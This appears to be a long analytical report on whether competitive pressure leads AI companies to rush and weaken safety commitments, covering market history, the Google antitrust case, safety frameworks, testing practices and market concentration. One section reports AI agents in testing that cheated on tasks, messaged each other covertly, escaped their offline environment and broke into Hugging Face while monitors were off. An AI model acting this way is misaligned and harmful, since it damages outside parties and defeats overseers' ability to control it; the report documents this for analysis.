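The average share for pioneers counts failed firms as zero. The average among survivors was 19 percent, and earlier studies' omission of failed firms accounts for almost half of the difference between their results and this one. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In the post-war categories, that gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years. Xerox, which many people think invented the office copier, faced about 30 manufacturers when it entered the market in 1959.

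Golder and Tellis chose some categories because their pioneers were famous or their leaders had lasted a long time, which should have made pioneers look better than they are. But the comparison with early leaders is less fair, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it is already winning. Its later success doesn't prove that waiting is a good strategy, since many other firms entered late and failed. The study also measures market share, not profit, so a pioneer that earned a fortune in five years and then disappeared counts as a failure. Golder and Tellis suggest that a small chance of lasting dominance may be valuable enough to justify the rush.

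Whether a company profits from being first depends on the market. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three main sources of advantage: a lead in technology, control of scarce resources such as shop space or distribution channels, and customers' loyalty. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) also describes the benefits of coming later. A follower can learn from the pioneer and enter with a newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change. Their later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, criticises writers who treat the advantage as automatic.

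*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* adds that pioneers do worse where customers care most about quality and where later entrants benefit more from newer technology, but better where customers value variety. AI models improve quickly and buyers care a lot about their quality, so on this evidence, the first company to sell a new kind of AI product should not expect to keep its lead for long.

The evidence is much less informative about a race to automate AI research. Crisco, a brand of vegetable shortening, was the only pioneer whose lasting lead Golder and Tellis could clearly attribute to being first. Unlike shortening, the best AI might help its owner invent a better one.

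### How Google Search kept its lead

Google entered the search market in 1998, after Yahoo, AltaVista and several others. It first won users with better results, then kept them partly by paying to be the default search engine, which many users never change. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, Google has paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default on nearly every mobile phone and in many desktop browsers.

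The payments also protect an advantage in data, through a loop like the one Korinek and Vipra describe for AI. Data on which results people click and which they ignore helps the search engine identify the pages that answer a question. More users also bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for the next default contract. A rival needs users to improve its results but can't easily get them without access to phones and browsers.

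In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken American antitrust law. It is legal to have a monopoly, but not to maintain one by unlawfully excluding competitors. The California Lawyers Association says Google's contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks gave it control of the main ways to reach users, and so a huge advantage in scale over rival search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo. Mehta found that this had in effect frozen the market.

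He decided on remedies in September 2025. The table summarises the main decisions, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) and Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*.

| Possible remedy | Decision |
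|---|---|
| Make Google sell its Chrome browser | Rejected |
| Make Google sell the Android operating system if other remedies fail | Rejected |
| Ban exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine | Ordered |
| Ban all payments for default placement | Rejected |
| Make phones and computers offer users a choice of search engine | Rejected |
| Make Google share search data with competitors | Ordered in part |

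Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data on how users interact with results, at no more than the marginal cost of providing them. It doesn't have to share its advertising data. California Insider's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* reports that Mehta allowed the payments to continue because ending them would hurt, and in some cases cripple, the many businesses that had come to rely on them.

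The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the remedies in the Google search case fail to address the conduct at the centre of it. Rivals can now pay for placement too, but Google can still offer far more because it earns more from each search. A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled the details of the final judgment, which limits default contracts to one year so that competitors can bid more often. Both Google and the government appealed in early 2026.

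Google's position lasted for more than one reason. Its early lead in quality gave it revenue and data, and the contracts then made both hard for rivals to obtain. The size of the payments suggests that quality alone was not enough, since Google would have had little reason to pay so much if users would have chosen its search engine anyway. But it may have been paying partly to stop a rival from buying the same placement. An AI company could gain a lasting position in a similar way without being first, by combining a good product with control over how people reach it.

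The courts were also slow. The government sued in October 2020 and won remedies almost five years later. In the meantime, AI had begun to challenge Google's dominance in search. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta as writing that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI products that threaten the primacy of traditional search. Google is one of the leading AI developers, but its dominance in search did not give it control of AI. A company that controlled the most advanced AI research might be much harder to displace with a new technology, because the next important technology could come from its own systems.

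### Quiet races leave few records

People remember the 737 MAX and Apollo 1 because they ended in disaster, and investigators then searched thousands of documents for mistakes. If investigators searched as thoroughly through projects that ended well, they would probably find countdown clocks and worried emails in many of them too. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* warned that it described the Apollo programme's deficiencies and not the programme as a whole.

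Suppose 100 companies each develop a risky product, and five of the products cause disasters, four of them after hurried development. If 80 of the companies hurried, hurried and unhurried products caused disasters at the same rate, 5 percent. If only 20 hurried, the rate was 20 percent for hurried products and 1.25 percent for the others, so hurried products were 16 times as likely to cause a disaster. The five disaster reports would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether haste increased the risk.

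Hand-picked examples of monopoly can be similarly misleading, because companies that lost their dominance are easy to forget. In 1964 a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's as the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Golder and Tellis expect most people to associate that description with McDonald's. They could correct for this bias because trade magazines had recorded who sold what and when. No comparable public record exists of the tests that companies skipped or the launches they delayed.

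Airbus competed with Boeing for the same airlines and also re-engined an existing aircraft, but its A320neo has had no disaster like those of the 737 MAX. No congressional committee has read Airbus's internal emails, so it is hard to tell whether the company was more careful, started with an aircraft that was easier to modify, or felt less pressure because it was ahead.

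## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies have shortened safety tests, released models before publishing reports on their dangers, and withdrawn promises to stop. They have also paused training, held back a powerful model, and let outside evaluators into their offices. Because the companies are always competing, the fact that competition preceded these decisions doesn't show that it caused them. The evidence is stronger when a company cites competition as its reason, or drops a settled plan soon after a rival's move, as Boeing did in 2011.

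### Google's response to ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had built chatbots but let only a limited number of outsiders try them. Within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, and one of its first advertisements contained a false claim about a space telescope. In April Bloomberg reported that employees had criticised Bard harshly in internal tests, and that the head of a review team had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready.

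Competition almost certainly changed Bard's launch date. Google already had the technology and had chosen to wait, then changed course in less than ten weeks. The episode is weaker evidence that competition leads companies to take dangerous shortcuts, because Bard's mistakes mostly just embarrassed Google. A company that rushes out an inaccurate chatbot might still be careful with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

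### Less time for testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into a single week before its launch that May. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. The accounts can both be true, since outsiders could have tested unfinished versions for months before employees ran the final tests in a week.

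In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who wanted more caution. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, adds that the tests had become less thorough and links the change to OpenAI's effort to keep its competitive edge. Eight sources is a lot for a report of this kind, but they were anonymous, and testers may not know why managers set a deadline.

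Four days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a different explanation for quicker tests. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert reviews. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the same document. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether the promised work had been done.

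The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how well a model was tested, since a small update needs less testing than a new model and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But some tests can't be hurried. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it has supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether they help people do dangerous work. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available, and faster development is enough to cause this even if no company cuts its safety budget.

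Safety reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety report, and called the early release experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the safety tests before the public starts using the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. None of the three companies gave competition as the reason.

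California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which used to be voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards they require at which level of capability. In OpenAI's, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

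1. It must first confirm that the danger from other developers has really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The third condition may be the weakest, because it gets easier to meet as rivals get more reckless. If another company already offers a dangerous capability publicly, a second unsafe model adds little to the total risk. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, since an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. But OpenAI must announce any change, which makes it harder to lower standards quietly.

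Anthropic's framework of October 2024 already had a clause like OpenAI's in a footnote. In 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if other companies ignored them. That same year, Meta reserved its highest danger level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model would no longer qualify once a competitor's could do the same harm.

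OpenAI's clause resembles the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it deters only a rival that would be worse off if OpenAI lowered its safeguards. A rival that had already decided to release an unsafe model might not care.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing alone

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Many readers took it as a promise to stop if safety fell behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the promise was conditional from the start. The table combines their account with the current policy.

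| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Pause | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 onwards | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards |

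Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now presents the measures that would keep catastrophic risk low as recommendations for the industry, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

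In this case, Anthropic itself named competition as a cause. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a company statement that cites "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and that no company could currently achieve the strictest security it had contemplated, against the most capable state hackers. Those problems would have existed without rivals. But a company that can't meet a requirement would normally wait until it can, and Anthropic's reason for not waiting is that others would go ahead.

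The two promises to delay are also less likely to apply in the situation people fear most, a close race that includes a reckless company. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable AI model, and the second requires strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one is safe. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model behaves in roughly the same way, being only as cautious as its lead allows.

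Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Every three to six months, it must now also publish a report on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must both approve the report. An outside review is required if the trust asks for one, or if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

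Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. This worried them less than it might have, since they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to support the new policy mainly because its risk reports and public list of safety goals make the company more transparent, and because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical, reporting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Both views are reasonable. Even an honest retreat from a promise gives other companies less reason to trust the next one, and in a stag hunt companies hold back only if they trust others to do the same.

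Other revisions are harder to connect with the race. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard stop theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers in question did not call for such protection. The timing of the second change invites suspicion, but neither stated reason involves competitors.

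### Nonprofits, advertising and shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns; the first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. In October 2025 the subsidiary dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Under a settlement with state authorities, it also kept a safety committee that can halt a release.

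The cap had limited how much investors could gain if OpenAI made very large profits, so removing it strengthened the incentive to race, at least on paper. The effect of the removal on day-to-day decisions is harder to find. The reports of hurried testing came from 2024 and early 2025, while the cap was still in place, and ten months after it was removed, OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons. Frontier models had become so expensive that investors could ask for better terms, so the restructuring was probably more a result of competition for money than a cause of any later shortcuts.

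In early 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. OpenAI promised that the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention, which may harm users, but that gives it no obvious reason to release a more dangerous model sooner. Advertising could even relieve some pressure, since a company with steady income depends less on impressing investors with its next release.

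Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Public shareholders can sell as soon as a rival looks stronger, so a delayed model could cost the company money within hours. A listed company also has a legal duty to disclose risks that a private company can more easily keep to itself. It is far too soon to see either effect in Anthropic's conduct. The listing can't have directly caused the February change to its policy, though a company preparing to sell shares might already have been considering how a promise to stop would look to buyers. Under that policy, the trust must be consulted on further changes, but the board approves them.

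### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives this sequence:

- **May:** Agents in training, which were supposed to work offline and separately, started leaving each other messages in a store of software packages. They also found a way through the store to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month.
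- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity crashed the store. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt it, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were.
- **8–13 July:** Agents stuck on a test of hacking skill set up a new message board. Looking for answers to the test, some of them broke into Hugging Face with passwords that users had exposed and flaws that nobody had known about.
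- **19–21 July:** An alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role the day after.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the behaviour of AI agents, and puts the number involved at about 1,200. The inquiry found that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

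OpenAI blames the break-in partly on the agents' training and partly on gaps in its own precautions. Training had rewarded some cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The tests also ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The tools that scan an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble were not running either. OpenAI calculates that the current version of those tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

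OpenAI does not name haste, a deadline or competition as a cause. Greenblatt's summary does not either, but that inquiry examined how the agents behaved and would not necessarily have shown why managers restarted the tests. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, with the "motives" behind the misbehaviour as a central question. Investigating the company's own motives would require different evidence, such as schedules, budgets and emails like the Boeing ones that congressional staff read.

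Some of the facts are consistent with OpenAI having hurried. Testing resumed within days of a crash that nobody fully understood, and a warning from May did not reach the people who needed it in July. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the customer protections, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, because monitoring would not have interfered with the measurements. But monitoring uses computing power, and OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Misjudging which work was dangerous would explain the missing monitors as well as haste would.

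Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and The Decoder notes that METR found dozens more incidents across all the major companies. The shared cause could be competition, but it could just as easily be the training methods the companies have in common.

### Pauses and restricted releases

After the break-in, OpenAI slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the models it planned to release next. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other experiments were waiting for safer test environments. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great.

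The announcement mentions no matching step by any rival, so the pause is evidence against the claim that no developer will ever slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that a developer would slow down over dangers that fall mainly on other people, because the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which gave the company strong reason to stop and repair its systems. The pause lasted only two weeks, although the delay to the largest run may have set the company back more.

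The hacking ability of a new model, Astra, gave OpenAI a second reason to be careful. On 7 August, when Astra was nearly finished, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid these safeguards could have kept calling the evidence unclear.

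In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos Preview, from general release. Gordon Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. Anthropic gave up sales to anyone it turned away, which a company competing only for customers would not be expected to do. But withholding a model can also benefit the company, which can still use the model itself, and keeping its best model from rivals is one way to turn a lead into a monopoly.

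Governments have forced some of the caution. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). It released the model to the public on 9 July. These restrictions show that companies can delay a launch when the government wants them to, but they are little evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

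Spending on safety is harder to judge because companies publish so little about it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. That is a substantial share, but only of the monitored work, not of the company's total computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. People close to the team said in 2024 that it had never received that much, which is a reason to wait for results this time. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, left in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalls his complaint that safety had taken a back seat to products.

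### What testing looks like in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began with a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing has therefore moved earlier. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

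Outsiders are also beginning to work inside the companies. In September, without waiting for others, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top would predict.

OpenAI delivered something smaller. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating.

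In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

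Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge. Competition seems to have improved the promise, which everyone could see and compare, more than the details of access. Apollo did secure the right to publish the limits of its work, so outsiders will be able to tell how much it was allowed to examine. The missing internal messages matter most to anyone trying to learn whether haste caused the next incident.

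### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has independent experts grade the companies about twice a year. The leaders' overall grades rose at first:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

In the summer of 2026, seven experts graded nine AI companies on safety. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic again came first and led in five of the six areas, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry was still failing on existential threats. That same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,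 study finds* (2026) described a review that found the leading companies were quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

A company's grade can rise while its promises weaken, because the graders depend heavily on what companies publish. A firm can improve its grade with a detailed risk report while dropping a commitment to stop. The institute also has its own position, having called for a pause in 2023. Its criteria and panels have changed between editions, so a change of half a grade from one edition to the next means little.

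Competition can't fully explain how careful an AI company is. The companies all face much the same competition for customers, chips and researchers, yet Anthropic has come first in each of these rankings and Meta received an F in the earliest one. A company's founders, owners and legal obligations leave it some choice about how careful to be, at least while a careful company can still keep up.

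## Whether leads in AI have lasted so far

A company that loses time to safety work can catch up only if leads in AI are short. In public rankings they usually have been. There are four common ways to measure a lead, and they can give different answers:

- **Matching time:** how many months pass before a rival's model is as capable.
- **Rankings:** how often first place changes hands on an independent index.
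- **Market share:** how much of customers' spending and use goes to each company.
- **Prices:** whether the leader can charge more than its rivals, and how fast a given level of capability gets cheaper.

The first two describe technology and the others describe business. A company can lose first place in every ranking and keep its customers.

### Who has ranked first

The longest public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single AI test is useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

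GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more leaders up to June 2026, which typically held first place for about seven weeks. The longest-lasting of them, OpenAI's o1, led for 98 days.

But companies often overtake their own models, so the table counts consecutive leading models from the same company as one lead. It uses the scores and release dates published by Epoch AI up to June 2026, and the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis after that. Other companies may have led briefly during the periods marked "at most".

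| First place from | Company | Leading models | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
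| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 | At most 141 |
| 28 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | At most 12 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Still first in early December |

The lead was much more stable when measured by company than one would think judging by the seven-week figure. OpenAI was in first place for 1,014 of the 1,183 days up to June 2026, or 86 percent, and no other company stayed there for three months. In eight of the 17 changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another.

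Many of these leads were tiny, though. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but GPT-4's true score could plausibly have been almost four points higher or more than five points lower. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in one version of the index and 0.8 points behind in a later version. The two indexes can also rank different models first. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but it was behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on the Epoch scores used in the table. An earlier version of Epoch's index had ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first. OpenAI was at or near the front for most of the period but rarely far ahead.

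### How long rivals take to catch up

By the same scores, it took almost a year for another company to match GPT-4, and between 96 and 103 days to match each of three later leading models, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

xAI's Grok 4 effectively matched OpenAI's o3 after 84 days. It scored 146.91 to o3's 147.06, a difference far too small to be meaningful, although no rival beat o3's score for seven months. Since late 2024, a rival has usually needed about three months to match or nearly match an important new model.

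### What the indexes leave out

The current version of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, stopped using the index for long-term trends in November 2026 because only the newest models had been re-scored on the new version. Raschka also warns that a difference between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as much as in the models.

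Epoch's index covers a longer period but partly relies on scores that developers report themselves. Both indexes leave out models without enough public results. Neither measures how much a model speeds up research inside the company that built it, which matters most to the argument about a permanent lead.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the lag of open models behind the frontier shows how long a leader can keep a capability to itself and a few rivals. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the overall leader was not clearly better than that model. The daily lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

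"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. To allow for errors in the scores, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, of almost seven months, since the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year.

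Other estimates cover particular skills. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a British government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and yaroslavvb's calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
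| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| One model, GLM-5.2, on the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking, British institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag in general capability has grown slightly. The longer lags further down the table are for different skills, so they don't show that it kept growing. Even a model six months behind can be formidable. GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking in October, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

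Open-weight and Chinese models overlap but aren't the same. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max without releasing its weights, and American companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released open models. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 reached a level on Epoch's scale that an American model had first passed about five weeks earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was more than four months behind by the same measure.

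Kimi K3 did better on the Intelligence Index, where it came third, three points behind the leader. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Kimi K3 is an exception among Chinese models, as it came second on a private test of long office projects, ahead of OpenAI's best model.

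American businesses have not always switched to free models when those models became good enough. A model that is free to download still costs money to run, and a company may worry about support or security. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that these "open-weight" models accounted for 11 percent of businesses' use of language models in 2025, down from 19 percent a year earlier. The share has probably risen since then, because much stronger Chinese models have come out.

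### What prices show

Goldstein and Salib explain that competition authorities often look for market power in prices, for example by checking whether prices rose after a merger. In AI, the price of the best model and the price of a fixed level of capability can move in opposite directions.

The price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes a week in July when xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released strong models. The cheapest model scoring 51 on the firm's index had cost $0.32 per task, and a week later a model with that score cost $0.21. Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place with 60 points, but its lead shrank from four points to one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind, cost $1.04 per task against Fable 5's $2.75.

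Prices for the most advanced models can still rise. In September OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Astra was better at coding but about equal on the general index. The increase isn't good evidence of monopoly, because Astra may cost more to run and customers could keep using Sol. Low prices aren't clear evidence of competition either, because investors may be covering a company's losses while it tries to drive rivals out.

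All this fits Goldstein and Salib's view that a leader can charge a premium only until followers arrive. It also shows that the premium can be large in the meantime.

### How concentrated the markets are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with 100 companies of equal size scores 100. Under guidelines from 2023, American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

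Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three contribute

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

The remaining 12 percent of the market could add at most 144 to the index, so the market was highly concentrated no matter who held that share. Squaring market shares gives large companies more weight, so a merger between two of them raises the index sharply. If OpenAI and Google had merged, the index would have risen by 1,134.

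The next table compares developers with their suppliers. The cloud shares are estimates by Synergy Research Group, and the chip share is the early-2024 estimate mentioned earlier. Including smaller companies would raise each index slightly.

| Market | Date | Largest shares | Index is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models for businesses | 2023 | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 12%, Google 7% | 2,693 |
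| Language models for businesses | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Cloud computing | Third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 |
| Graphics processors for AI data centres | Early 2024 | Nvidia 98% | 9,604 |

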